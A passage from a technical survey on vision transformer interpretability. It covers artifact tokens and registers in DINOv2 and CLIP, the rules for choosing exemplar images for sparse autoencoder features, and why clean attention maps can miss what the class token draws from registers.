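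| OpenCLIP | 78.2 / 78.1 | 26.6 / 26.7 | 0.702 / 0.661 | 38.8 / 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 / 84.8 | 46.6 / 47.9 | 0.378 / 0.366 | 35.3 / 55.4 |

Registers removed the abnormal norms from the patch tokens of all three models and made their attention maps much cleaner. Segmentation and depth estimation improved only slightly. Object discovery improved greatly in two of the models, although DINOv2 with registers still scored below the original DINO's 61.9.

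OpenCLIP got slightly worse at object discovery with registers because LOST used this model's value vectors from the attention layer, which showed no artifacts even without registers. The artifacts were clearly visible in the queries and keys. Whether a token looks abnormal can therefore depend on which of its vectors a researcher examines.

A single register removed the visible artifacts and gave most of the improvement on segmentation and depth, while ImageNet accuracy kept rising with more registers. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that registers removed the high norms, while a change to the attention mechanism reduced them but left some.

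The registers seem to take over the artifacts' role. In a DINOv2 model with registers, all the tokens with very high norms are registers. On the aircraft dataset, a probe on an artifact token scored 73.3% in a model without registers, and a probe on the register scored 71.1% in a model with one. Probes predicted the position of ordinary patches with 66.3% accuracy without registers and 65.8% with four. Registers therefore fix the small share of tokens that were artifacts but do not make the remaining patch tokens more local.

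### Do these tokens vary between images?

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, disputed the idea that artifact tokens store information about the image. In the giant DINOv2 model, over 500 ImageNet images, artifact tokens had an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for normal tokens. Artifact tokens in the same image also pointed in almost the same direction, differing by an average of 3.1 degrees, compared with 72.8 degrees between patch tokens of any kind. The average artifact token of each image differed by only 5.5 degrees from those of other images, which suggested that artifact tokens carried essentially no local or global information about the input.

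Their explanation starts with multiplying a vector by the same matrix many times. Suppose a matrix doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. After ten multiplications, (1, 5) becomes (1024, 5) and (3, −4) becomes (3072, −4). The vectors started more than 90 degrees apart, but they are now very long and less than half a degree apart.

A transformer's layers differ from one another and are not linear, so Wang and colleagues approximated each layer i by a matrix $E_i$. To do this they assumed an image with only one token, which makes every attention weight equal to 1. They then multiplied the matrices together:

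$$G_i = E_i\,E_{i-1}\cdots E_0 .$$

The leading left singular vector of $G_i$ is the output direction that the combined layers stretch most. Computing it requires only the model's weights, yet after layer 20 it was very close to the measured direction of the artifacts. The vector does not predict which patches will become artifacts, because that depends on the image.

Wang and colleagues used the predicted direction to detect artifacts and repair the model without retraining it from scratch. They fine-tuned the model to pull each artifact towards a weighted average of its neighbours, adjusting only the singular values of some weight matrices in the ten layers before the artifacts appear. Fine-tuning on 30,000 images took about six hours on one graphics processor. The segmentation score on ADE20k rose from 48.8 to 51.1, compared with 49.0 for the model with registers. ImageNet accuracy fell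 from 86.5% to 86.3%, while the model with registers reached 87.1%. The small loss fits the claim that artifacts hold little useful information, although the fine-tuned model may have moved that information elsewhere.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, explained how the probe results and the angle measurements could both be correct. They studied the second-to-last layer of the giant DINOv2 model with registers. One register had by far the highest norm in every image, and its average cosine similarity between images was 0.9989. A few dimensions with enormous values determined this similarity almost entirely, so the reasoning in *SINDER*, by which the register should contain almost nothing about the image, may not hold here.

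A small invented example shows the effect. Let the same register have the vectors (400, 10, 0) for a picture of a dog and (400, 0, 10) for a picture of a boat. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{400 \times 400}{400^2 + 10^2} \approx 0.9994 ,$$

although the last two numbers distinguish the pictures perfectly. A linear probe can ignore the first number and use the other two.

The model itself can do the same through LayerNorm's learned constants. If the constant is 0.01 for the first dimension and 1 for the others, the vectors become (4, 10, 0) and (4, 0, 10), and their similarity is only 0.14. Lappe and Giese found that LayerNorm did shrink the huge dimensions in the real model. The key and value matrices that follow can reduce them further. Vectors from different images can therefore be very similar and still hold plenty of image-specific content, and the classification probes are better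 evidence of whether they do than the angles are.

Research on individual activations supports this division. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) also examined vision transformers and found fewer than four extremely large activations in some of them. In a large CLIP model, it replaced the two largest with zero or with their average values, and concluded that they act as fixed biases the model needs. The dimensions with huge activations may thus be nearly constant, while those with smaller activations vary with the image.

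### Whether the model needs the content

In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) replaced the registers after every layer to test whether the model uses their content. They tried zeros, the average register over 5,000 images, random noise with matching statistics, and registers from other images. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet classification and Pascal VOC segmentation for the small models.

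| Registers | DINOv2, classification | DINOv2, segmentation | DINOv3, classification | DINOv3, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| From other images | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

Setting the registers to zero seriously hurt performance, but replacing them with registers from unrelated images had almost no effect. A zero vector is unlike anything a register normally contains, and the disturbance it causes grows from layer to layer. The model evidently depends on having register-like values in those positions, but for these tasks it doesn't matter which image they came from. By contrast, replacing the class token with its average reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance.

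Parodi and colleagues could still decode the class from individual registers, so the registers contained class information, but it was unnecessary. They got the same results with Base models but did not test the large models in which DINOv2's artifacts first appeared. Lappe and Giese found that the class token attends mostly to registers only in the larger models, so the registers' content may well matter more there.

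### Smaller models and other architectures

Most of the evidence so far comes from the DINOv2 family. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments of Darcet and colleagues on a wider range of models. They confirmed the main results for the giant DINOv2 model, but several of those results did not hold for all the models.

Size alone does not determine whether a model has artifacts. OpenCLIP Base had at least as many high-norm tokens as the much larger OpenCLIP Huge. DeiT-III Small also had them, but DINOv2 Small and Base did not. Bach, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, also found high-norm tokens in DeiT-III Small. In their experiments, registers only partly removed these tokens and modestly improved performance.

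High norms and bright spots in attention maps can also occur separately. In the giant DINOv2 model, the norm map and the attention map look nearly identical, which is probably why Darcet and colleagues treated high norms and bright spots as the same thing. But in DINOv2 Large, Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches that dominated the attention map without having a high norm at the output. This is possible because an attention weight depends on a token's key, which the model computes from the normalised vector. In the last block of DINOv2 Large, some tokens had unusually long keys but unusually short value vectors, so they could receive a lot of attention and still contribute little.

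Baxevanakis and colleagues defined outliers as the top 2% of tokens in each model so they could compare models with very different norms. They then repeated the single-token classification test on ImageNet. Swin and PVT are hierarchical models that progressively merge patches into coarser grids. They have no class token, so their first column uses the average of the patches.

| Model | Class token | Ordinary patch | Top 2% by norm |
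|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant | 81.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| DeiT-III Medium | 81.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| OpenCLIP Base | 75.8 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| DINOv2 Small | 74.8 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Swin Small | 82.0 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 80.9 | 69.3 | 63.5 |

In the first three models, high-norm tokens were clearly better at identifying the image. The gap for the giant DINOv2 model was 18.3 points, but Darcet and colleagues measured 3.2 points on the same dataset, so the size of the gap depends on details of the test. DINOv2 Small showed almost no gap, as expected for a model without artifacts.

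The loss of local information was less consistent. Pixel reconstruction was worse from high-norm tokens than from ordinary tokens in all four standard vision transformers. Accuracy in predicting position fell from 45.5% for ordinary tokens to 7.6% for high-norm tokens in the giant DINOv2 model, but it barely differed in DeiT-III Medium and was slightly higher for high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP Base. In PVT-b2, it was 100% for high-norm tokens and 37.8% for ordinary ones. PVT contains convolutions that preserve location information, and its high-norm tokens appear to have a different function.

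Taking the top 2% also produces "outliers" in models that have none. In DINOv2 Small, the selected patches were less like their neighbours than ordinary patches were, the opposite of the pattern in the giant model. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the top 2.37% of tokens in a middle layer of DINOv2 Small, and these tokens too may be only the upper end of an ordinary range.

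### The effect on image scores

A feature's activation grows with the norm of the token. If the feature's direction w has length 1 and makes an angle $\theta_j$ with the vector of patch j, then

$$h_j = w \cdot x_j = \lVert x_j \rVert \cos\theta_j .$$

An artifact can therefore produce a large activation even when it matches the feature poorly. For example, with the average norms from *SINDER*, a normal patch on a bird whose cosine with a bird feature is 0.5 would have an activation of 57.6 × 0.5 = 28.8. An artifact with a cosine of only 0.1 would have a higher activation of 434 × 0.1 = 43.4.

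The next example uses three invented images on a 16 by 16 grid, with a threshold of 5 for the count. All other patches have an activation of 0.

| Image | Active patches | Maximum | Mean | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bird | 20 at 28.8 | 28.8 | **2.25** | **20** |
| Small bird | 4 at 28.8 | 28.8 | 0.45 | 4 |
| Empty beach | 6 artifacts at 43.4 | **43.4** | 1.02 | 6 |

The image of the empty beach scores higher than both bird images under the maximum, but higher than only the small-bird image under the mean and the count. A bird would have to cover at least ten patches for its image to outscore the beach under the mean, and at least seven under the count.

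If all three images instead have the same six artifacts, the mean and the count rank the large bird first, the small bird second and the beach last, because the artifacts add the same amount to each image's score. These two rules go wrong when the number of artifacts varies between images. The maximum here is 43.4 for all three images, so it no longer distinguishes the birds from the empty beach. In a real model, slight differences between the artifacts would break the tie.

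A feature avoids this problem if its direction makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the artifacts, because the dot product is then negative and the ReLU in a typical sparse autoencoder would normally set it to zero. Scaling all the tokens to the same length before computing activations also helps, since the bird patches would then have an activation of 0.5 and the artifacts only 0.1.

Rescaling does not help if the artifact contains information about the bird. The maximum may then correctly rank pictures of birds first, but the heatmap will be bright on the sky. The exemplars give some indication of whether this is happening. If they all show birds and the bright cell is always on blank background, the artifact probably carries image-level information. If they have nothing in common except the bright cell, the activation more likely comes from the part of the artifact that is the same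 in every image.

In a model with registers, a researcher should exclude the registers when computing patch scores. Otherwise, a maximum over all tokens could come from a register, which has a high norm and no location in the image.

Removing artifacts from a model without registers requires a norm cut-off that suits the model. A cut-off of 150 works for the giant DINOv2 model but would discard nearly every patch in DeiT-III Small, where most norms lie between 200 and 900. The norms in DeiT-III Small also tail off gradually, so no gap separates the highest ones. Removing the 2% of patches with the highest norms discards about five patches per image on a 16 by 16 grid, even in a model without artifacts, and some of those patches may show the object. A plot of the model's norms shows whether there is a separate group to remove.

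## Choosing example images for sparse autoencoder features, from 2024

In 2024, researchers began publishing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for vision transformers, mostly for CLIP's image encoder. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, and researchers usually label each feature by looking at a few top-scoring images, so how they choose those images affects almost every label.

Some studies train the SAE on a single vector per image, which makes ranking images simple. Studies that train on patches can show where in an image a feature is active, but they need a rule for aggregating patch activations to rank images.

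### One vector per image

Fry (2024), in *Towards multimodal interpretability*, trained an SAE on the class token in a later layer of a large CLIP model. Fry chose the class token to get features relevant to the whole image, and a later layer to get more abstract ones. The exemplars for each feature were the 16 images that activated it most.

Many of the features describe whole images. Some respond to pixelated pictures, museum exhibits or groups of identical animals, and others to things from France or Italy. One example image for the Italy feature is a photo of a dog, which fits only because its watermark includes a web address ending in ".it". Without a heatmap highlighting the watermark, a viewer might dismiss the photo as a mistake.

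Fry also generated images that strongly activate a few of the features, to check whether the exemplars were misleading. The image for a tennis feature contained rackets, balls, a wristband and the letters "ATP", the initials of a tennis players' association. This supports the label without relying on which photographs are in ImageNet.

Most features in the dictionary were rarely active, responded to apparently random images and had nearly identical directions. In a version with a quarter as many features, one image activated 6,458 of them, or 39.42%. Example images are of little help in interpreting such features, even when no aggregation rule complicates the choice of images.

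Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on the class token at four layers of a large CLIP model and on the model's final output vector. For one dictionary of 12,288 features, they compared each feature's top 16 images with those of every other feature. Only about 16,000 of the roughly 75 million feature pairs shared an image.

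Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, used CLIP's final image vector. Because CLIP compares this vector with text, they could name features without looking at images, by finding close matches between each feature's decoder direction and CLIP's vectors for a list of words. One feature had a similarity of 0.59 with "smile", and its top images and captions involved smiling people. Only 140 features in a dictionary of several thousand received a name that passed their checks.

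This kind of naming works only if the same directions represent a concept in both images and text. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) describes mixed results from SAEs trained on CLIP's shared space, because many features are active only for images or only for text. The closest word may be a poor name for a feature that is never active for text. Fry also spent less than a day trying to match features to text and reported that it "did not work at all". Those features came from inside the image encoder, before the projection into the space shared with text, which may explain the failure.

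### Starting from chosen patches

Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs on randomly sampled patch tokens from CLIP and DINOv2. In their tool, a user highlights some patches of an image. The tool adds up each feature's activations over those patches, picks the features with the largest totals, and shows other images that strongly activate them. Because the sum covers only the highlighted patches, activations in the background don't affect which features are picked, even if the user highlights only the three patches that show a bird's wing.

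Stevens and colleagues interpret a feature by looking at the image patches that activate it most. This resembles the maximum rule, but they subtract the average vector and scale every token to length 1 before training, so artifact tokens cannot score highly because of their length alone.

Researchers may label a feature differently depending on whether they start from an image or from the feature itself. One DINOv2 feature was active on pictures of Brazil that the researchers had chosen, but its top images in ImageNet were of lamps, so they concluded that it was not a reliable Brazil feature. A CLIP feature was more convincing because it was active on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving at Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag.

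Country features therefore appear in SAEs trained on patches as well as those trained on the class token. This fits the earlier evidence that patch tokens in late layers hold information about the whole image, and means training on patches does not guarantee local features.

### PatchSAE step by step

PatchSAE, the method of Lim and colleagues, uses both kinds of token:

1. Pass an image through CLIP's Base model with 16-pixel patches, and take the class token and 196 patch tokens after layer 11 of 12.
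2. Train one SAE with 49,152 features on all of these tokens, giving every token equal weight in the loss.
3. For each feature, average the activations over the patches of each image, and keep the images with the highest averages as "reference images".
4. To list the concepts in an image, count the patches on which each feature's activation exceeds 0.2.
5. Add up these counts over a class or a whole dataset to find its most typical features.
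6. To show where a feature is active, use its activation map as a soft mask.

The method uses the mean to choose reference images and the count to list concepts. The description of the reference images is slightly ambiguous, because a diagram specifies the mean but the text refers to "image-level activations", which Lim and colleagues define elsewhere as the count. The steps above follow the diagram.

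The mean compares different images for the same feature, while the count compares different features within the same image. Take an invented photo of a man in a woollen jumper who is wearing a watch:

| Feature | Active patches | Mean activation | Patches above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wristwatch | 2 at 8 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Knitted wool | 120 at 0.3 | 0.18 | 120 |
| Soft indoor light | 196 at 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

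Wool is the photo's main concept by count and the watch is far behind, although the watch feature is about 27 times as strong where it is active. The light feature is missing from the list because it never reaches the threshold. The photo could still be a reference image for the light feature if few other images have a higher average.

For the watch feature, close-ups have higher means. A watch that covers 60 patches with an activation of 3 gives a mean of 0.92, about 11 times the mean for the watch in this photo. The reference images would probably make the feature easy to recognise, but the count would then place the feature near the bottom of the list for most photos of people wearing watches.

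A texture's count depends on the threshold, as it did for the carpet in the earlier ranking. If the wool feature's activation were 0.19 instead of 0.3, its count would be 0.

Adding up the counts across a class can make the imbalance worse. Suppose 100 photos labelled "wristwatch" each show a watch on two patches, and ten of them also show wool on 120 patches each. The totals are 200 for the watch feature and 1,200 for the wool feature, even though wool appears in only a tenth of the photos.

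Lim and colleagues tested whether the features with the highest class totals matter to CLIP's predictions. ImageNet accuracy was 68.25% for the original model, 64.82% when the SAE's full reconstruction replaced the layer's output, and 0.1% with every feature switched off. Switching off the top features of each class reduced accuracy sharply. Switching off the same number of random features, or of features common across the whole dataset, made little difference unless the number was large.

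The count therefore finds features that matter to the classification. But the experiment did not compare it with another rule, so it may still miss important features of small objects. ImageNet is also a favourable test because the labelled object often fills much of the picture.

The mean can still pick out images of small things. One PatchSAE feature responds to the word "MILK", which would usually cover only a few patches. If the feature is inactive on every image without the word, an image with the word will rank near the top even if its average is tiny. The mean is a problem for small objects mainly when the feature is also faintly active over large areas of other images.

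### The studies side by side

The table summarises the choices these studies made. The fifth column shows how they chose or ranked images for a feature.

| Study | Model | Layer | Tokens used in training | Ranking | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fry | CLIP Large | A later layer | Class token | Class-token activation | None |
| Pach and colleagues | CLIP Large | 11, 17, 22, 23 and final output | Class token | Class-token activation | None |
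| Zaigrajew and colleagues | CLIP Base and Large | Final output | One vector per image | Activation on that vector | None |
| Stevens and colleagues | CLIP Base and DINOv2 | An intermediate layer | Random patches | Most active patches | Activation map |
| Lim and colleagues | CLIP Base | 11 | Class token and all patches | Mean over patches | Activation map |

Comparing exemplars from different rows would not isolate the effect of the ranking rule, because the models, layers and dictionaries also differ. None of the studies compared here keeps a feature fixed and changes only the rule, so the size of the effect in real SAEs is unknown, although the arithmetic shows that it can be large.

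PatchSAE would be well suited to such an experiment because each of its features has a value on every patch and on the class token. A researcher could compute the maximum, mean, count and class-token scores from the same activations and compare the top images. Pach and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of example images by dividing the number of shared images by the number of distinct images across both sets. If two rules each chose 16 images and shared eight, the overlap would be 8/24, or one third.

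### Different tokens activate different numbers of features

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many features each kind of token activates. They trained SAEs with 49,152 features on all 50 tokens (49 patch tokens and a class token) of a Base CLIP model with 32-pixel patches. Their most detailed figures are for the first six layers, at the output of the small network that transforms each token separately. The table shows the results for one setting of the sparsity penalty.

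| Layer | Average per token | Whole image | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 2,863 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 250 | 11,701 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 294 | 14,676 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 417 | 20,666 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 406 | 20,074 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 368 | 18,387 | 31.4 |

The whole-image figure seems to count a feature once for every token on which it is active. It is close to 50 times the average per token, and with a weaker penalty it reached 94,365, nearly twice the number of features in the dictionary, so it is not the number of different features in an image.

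The class-token rule would hardly work in the earliest layers. With 3.4 active features per image in layer 0, an average feature would have a positive score on only about one image in 14,500. The active features may also be largely the same across images, because the class token starts out identical for every image.

The number of active features depends strongly on the sparsity penalty. With a penalty ten times weaker, the class token in layer 5 activated 1,285 features instead of 31. But Joseph and colleagues found a similar contrast in the residual stream, where patch tokens activated about 300 to 700 features and the class token went from few active features to many around layers 6 and 7. Patches near the centre of the image had more active features than those near the edge. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the centre contains more information.

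Training on only one kind of token also changes the dictionary. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on the same layer of the same model, once with the class token alone and once with all tokens. The all-token SAE had 149 active features per token and a reconstruction error of 0.0025, compared with 25 and 0.0009 for the class-token SAE. The all-token SAE also had more features that were both frequently and strongly active, and the researchers found more interpretable features in that group.

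In the all-token version, the class token is only one of the 197 tokens in the loss, about 0.5%. The dictionary may therefore represent the class token poorly even if it represents patches well, and an average error over all tokens would hardly show this.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on ten positions per image in a convolutional network. To avoid spending effort on plain backgrounds, Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. In a vision transformer with artifact tokens, the same method could favour the background. With the average norms that Wang and colleagues measured in the giant DINOv2 model, six artifacts among 256 patches would make up about 15% of the sample, compared with about 2% under uniform sampling.

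### How labels and scores depend on the exemplars

An automatic labelling system that works from example images can only describe what those images show. If the selection rule picks images of carpets for a dog feature, a language model may accurately describe carpets. Numerical scores can have the same weakness.

Pach and colleagues designed a monosemanticity score to measure whether a feature responds to one kind of image. Let $s_{nm}$ be the similarity of images n and m according to a separate image encoder, and $\tilde a_n$ the feature's activation on image n, rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The score is the average similarity of all pairs, weighted by the product of their activations:

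$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

This version follows the paper's description of the score as a weighted average. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but with that formula, a feature active on few images could not reach the reported scores near 1.

The score uses one activation per image, which suits a class token, but a patch feature needs a rule for aggregating its activations across patches. In this invented example, a fourth image has an activation of 0 on every patch, so it adds nothing to the sums.

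| Image | Maximum | Maximum, rescaled | Count | Count, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Dog indoors | 8 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Carpet | 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 |

Suppose the two dog pictures have a similarity of 0.8 and each has a similarity of 0.1 with the carpet. The feature would look fairly monosemantic with the maximum, where it scores 0.67, but much less so with the count, where it scores 0.18.

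In the study, the average score for CLIP's final output rose from 0.01 for the original dimensions to 0.19 for an SAE with four times as many features. The best feature in the largest SAE scored 1.00, but a feature that is active on only two nearly identical photos could also score 1.00. The scale of the scores also depends on the separate encoder, since the original dimensions scored 0.48 when it was a CLIP model instead of DINOv2.

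To test whether the score matched human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each feature in a pair and asked which set looked more similar and focused. The majority answer agreed with the score for 79.0% of 1,000 pairs. Agreement was about 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and over 90% when they differed by more than 0.8. But the top images and the score came from the same activations, so a misleading set of images could have skewed both the score and people's answers.

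PatchSAE's label entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over ImageNet classes, has a similar limitation because it uses the reference images. The entropy formula is the same as the earlier one for attention weights, with each class's share of the total activation in place of the weight. If one rule selects images where terriers account for 90% of the activation and poodles for 10%, the entropy is 0.33. If another rule selects images with an equal split, the entropy is 0.69, and the feature seems less specific even though only the choice of images has changed.

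The choice of example images can also affect a test of what a feature does. Pach and colleagues trained another SAE on individual tokens for use with LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They fixed one feature at a high value on every token of a white image, asked LLaVA for a one-word description, and compared the word with the feature's top 16 images. The average similarity was 0.259, up from 0.212 when the feature was left alone. If the selection rule had picked images of knitwear for a watch feature, the word "watch" would have scored poorly even though fixing the feature had worked.

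Looking at examples from the whole range of activations can make labels less dependent on the top images. Gorton divided the range from zero to the highest activation into ten equal intervals and sampled examples from each. In the earlier bird example, artifacts reached 43.4 and birds reached 28.8, so the top three intervals would contain only artifacts. Birds would appear in the seventh, so a researcher would at least notice that the feature also responds to something else.

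Researchers can also name a feature by its effect on the model. Joseph and colleagues set a feature to a high value on all patches and recorded which of 5,000 words became more likely as CLIP's description of the image. Raising one feature shifted nearly all the probability to "dragon". But only 1,322 of the 12,000 features in the last layer had an effect above the researchers' threshold. One feature below the threshold favoured "sand", "desert", "beach" and "floor", perhaps because the list had no word for what it represented. The method doesn't require choosing example images, but setting a feature high on every patch is unusual for features that normally activate on only one or two.

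### What each choice is good for

The class token is the better choice for studying what reaches CLIP's output, because the final image vector comes from it alone. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a classifier on these vectors to predict gender in celebrity photos, then changed individual features. Raising "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction towards male, and raising "blonde" moved it towards female.

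Class-token features also summarize an image more briefly. In Fry's SAE, an image activated 26 features on average, few enough for a web game in which players guess the picture from its features. PatchSAE has 149 active features on each of 197 tokens, or about 29,000 activations per image, so they have to be aggregated in some way.

Individual patches can matter when another system uses their vectors. LLaVA receives many token vectors from CLIP instead of a single image vector, so Pach and colleagues used individual tokens to control it. Lowering a "knife" feature on all of them made LLaVA stop mentioning the knives in a photo, but it still described the strawberries and the wooden board. Stevens and colleagues edited patch features in a segmentation model, which labels each patch from its own vector. They could suppress "sand" or "grass" without changing the rest of the scene.

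An SAE trained on all tokens can serve both purposes. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a word written on a picture changes the predicted class. Joseph and colleagues switched off 495 last-layer features related to writing, about 1% of the dictionary. Accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on one set of attacks and from 0.54 to 0.79 on another, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Patch tokens cannot affect CLIP's output after the last layer, so the improvement presumably came from the features' values on the class token, even though most of the SAE's training data were patch tokens.

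The best layer may depend on how much of the image a feature covers. Joseph and colleagues removed features for blond hair from a gender classifier, and features for land or water backgrounds from a bird classifier. Removing hair features raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images most in layers 7 and 8, from 77.8% to 81.1%. Removing background features raised it most in layer 2, from 22.4% to 24.6%. The researchers suggested that widespread features may be easier to isolate in early layers and local ones in later layers. But when they allowed a larger loss of accuracy in other groups, the best layers were 9 for hair and 5 for backgrounds.

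Only patch activations can locate parts and places within an image. Lim and colleagues compared two pictures of hens in different settings. A hen feature was active on the bird in both, while features for "yellow" and "net" were each active in only one. A class-token SAE might have found the same three concepts but could not have assigned them to regions. However, a feature is not always active in the same region as the evidence for it.

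## Clean attention maps that leave out what the class token uses, 2025

Adding registers to DINOv2 removed the bright spots from its attention maps, which again looked like outlines of objects. But the class token can also attend to the registers, which the maps leave out because they don't correspond to image patches. If the class token takes most of its information from the registers, a clean map may show little about how the model forms its image vector.

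### The patch integration assumption

In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) call the usual reading of an attention map the patch integration assumption. Under this assumption, the image vector is an average of patch vectors weighted by the class token's attention in the last layer, so the brightest patches on the map contribute most to it.

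The class token's vector after the last attention step has other parts too:

$$o_{\text{cls}} = \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{patches}} a_j v_j}_{\text{patches}} + \underbrace{\sum_{r \in \text{registers}} a_r v_r}_{\text{registers}} + \underbrace{a_{\text{cls}} v_{\text{cls}}}_{\text{attention to itself}} + \underbrace{x_{\text{cls}}}_{\text{skip connection}} .$$

As before, each $a$ is an attention weight and each $v$ is a value vector. The class token as it enters the layer is $x_{\text{cls}}$. The assumption is accurate when the patch sum determines the result. The attention map shows only the weights in that sum.

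This matters when a researcher ranks images by a feature's activation on the class token and then uses the attention map to locate the feature. Suppose the feature scores 10 on an image, with 1 coming from the patches, 6 from the registers and 3 from the skip connection. The map can help locate only the 1 that came from the patches.

Plotting software usually rescales an attention map to its brightest cell, which hides how much of the total attention the patches receive. Patch weights of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 then look the same as weights of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.19, although the patches receive 5% of the attention in the first case and 95% in the second.

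### How attention splits in four model sizes

Lappe and Giese measured how the class token's attention splits between patches and registers in the four DINOv2 models with registers: Small (21 million parameters), Base (86 million), Large (300 million) and giant (1.1 billion). For each COCO validation image, they averaged the class token's last-layer attention weights over the heads, then summed them separately for patches and registers. The two shares add up to 1, so the calculation apparently leaves out the class token's attention to itself.

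The Small and Base models attended mainly to patches, while the Large and giant models attended more to registers. In the giant model, the share of attention that went to patches ranged from almost none to most of it, depending on the image.

Parodi and colleagues report that in the smaller DINOv2 models, the class token directed 17.9% (Small) and 25.6% (Base) of its last-layer attention to the four registers. In Base, nearly all of that attention went to a single register. The shares were higher in DINOv3, at 29.1% for Small and 30.6% for Base.

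The registers may receive a large share of attention and still have little influence, since their value vectors could be short or repeat what the patches already supply.

### Letting the class token see one kind of token

To measure influence, Lappe and Giese set the last layer's attention to all registers to zero, which left an output based on patches alone. They then set the attention to all patches to zero instead, to get an output based on registers alone. They left the skip connection out of this comparison and studied it separately.

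They compared each partial output with the full one using centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that Raghu and colleagues had used to compare tokens with patches. Let each row of X be the full output for one image, and each row of Y the partial output for the same image, after subtracting the average row from each. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}} .$$

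The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of images, so it shows which images the model treats as alike. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it equals the sum of the products of matching entries in two such matrices. CKA is 1 if the matrices are the same up to a constant factor and 0 if they have nothing in common.

In this invented example, the registers supply the animal and the patches supply the setting:

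| Photograph | From registers | From patches | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Dog on a sofa | (3, 0) | (0, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Cat on a lawn | (−3, 0) | (0, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| Cat on a sofa | (−3, 0) | (0, −1) | (−3, −1) |

The CKA with the full output is 0.99 for the registers and 0.11 for the patches. The full output groups the photographs mainly by animal, but the attention map could only show where the class token got information about "lawn" or "sofa".

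Subtracting the average matters because registers look almost identical across images. The subtraction removes anything they add equally to every image, so a high score for the registers must come from content that varies between images.

In the Small and Base models, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly. The match became much weaker as model size increased, and in the giant model the register-only output was closer to the full output than the patch-only output was. Lappe and Giese found the same pattern on ImageNet.

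They also tested whether the partial outputs preserved class information. They trained a classifier on the full output for one image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then measured its top-five accuracy on the patch-only and register-only outputs for one other image per class. The patch-only output did poorly in the Large and giant models.

Lappe and Giese concluded that the class token in these models does not extract class information from the final patch tokens. Their test supports a slightly narrower claim, because the classifier was not trained on patch-only vectors, and patches might supply class information in dimensions it does not use. Training a new classifier on the patch-only output would settle this. The final patch tokens can hold class information, as Darcet and colleagues found when they probed single tokens in a model without registers.

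### A clean map with an unrelated output

For one photograph, Lappe and Giese found that the giant model's attention map had large artifacts without registers and was clean with them. They then used the weights on the clean map to compute the patch-only output of the model with registers. That output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output, so the two vectors were almost at right angles.

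This is a more extreme result than it may seem. If p is the patch part of the output and r is the register part, and the full output is their sum, then

$$\cos(p,\, p + r) = \frac{\lVert p \rVert^2 + p \cdot r}{\lVert p \rVert\,\lVert p + r \rVert} .$$

If r is three times as long as p and at right angles to it, the similarity is still 0.32. Without cancellation, r would have to be about 100 times as long as p to bring the similarity down to 0.01. Alternatively, the registers could cancel what the patches add. For example, if p is (1, 0) and r is (−1, 3), the sum is (0, 3), which has no component along p. Lappe and Giese do not report which of these happened.

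They note that the gap is not this large in every image. The photograph shows how badly a clean map can fail, but the CKA results are better evidence of how the model usually behaves.

### The skip connection in models without registers

Leaving out registers may not solve the problem. The class token is present from the first layer, so it can gradually accumulate information about the image and carry it forward through the skip connection, much as a register would. Lappe and Giese looked for this in the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers.

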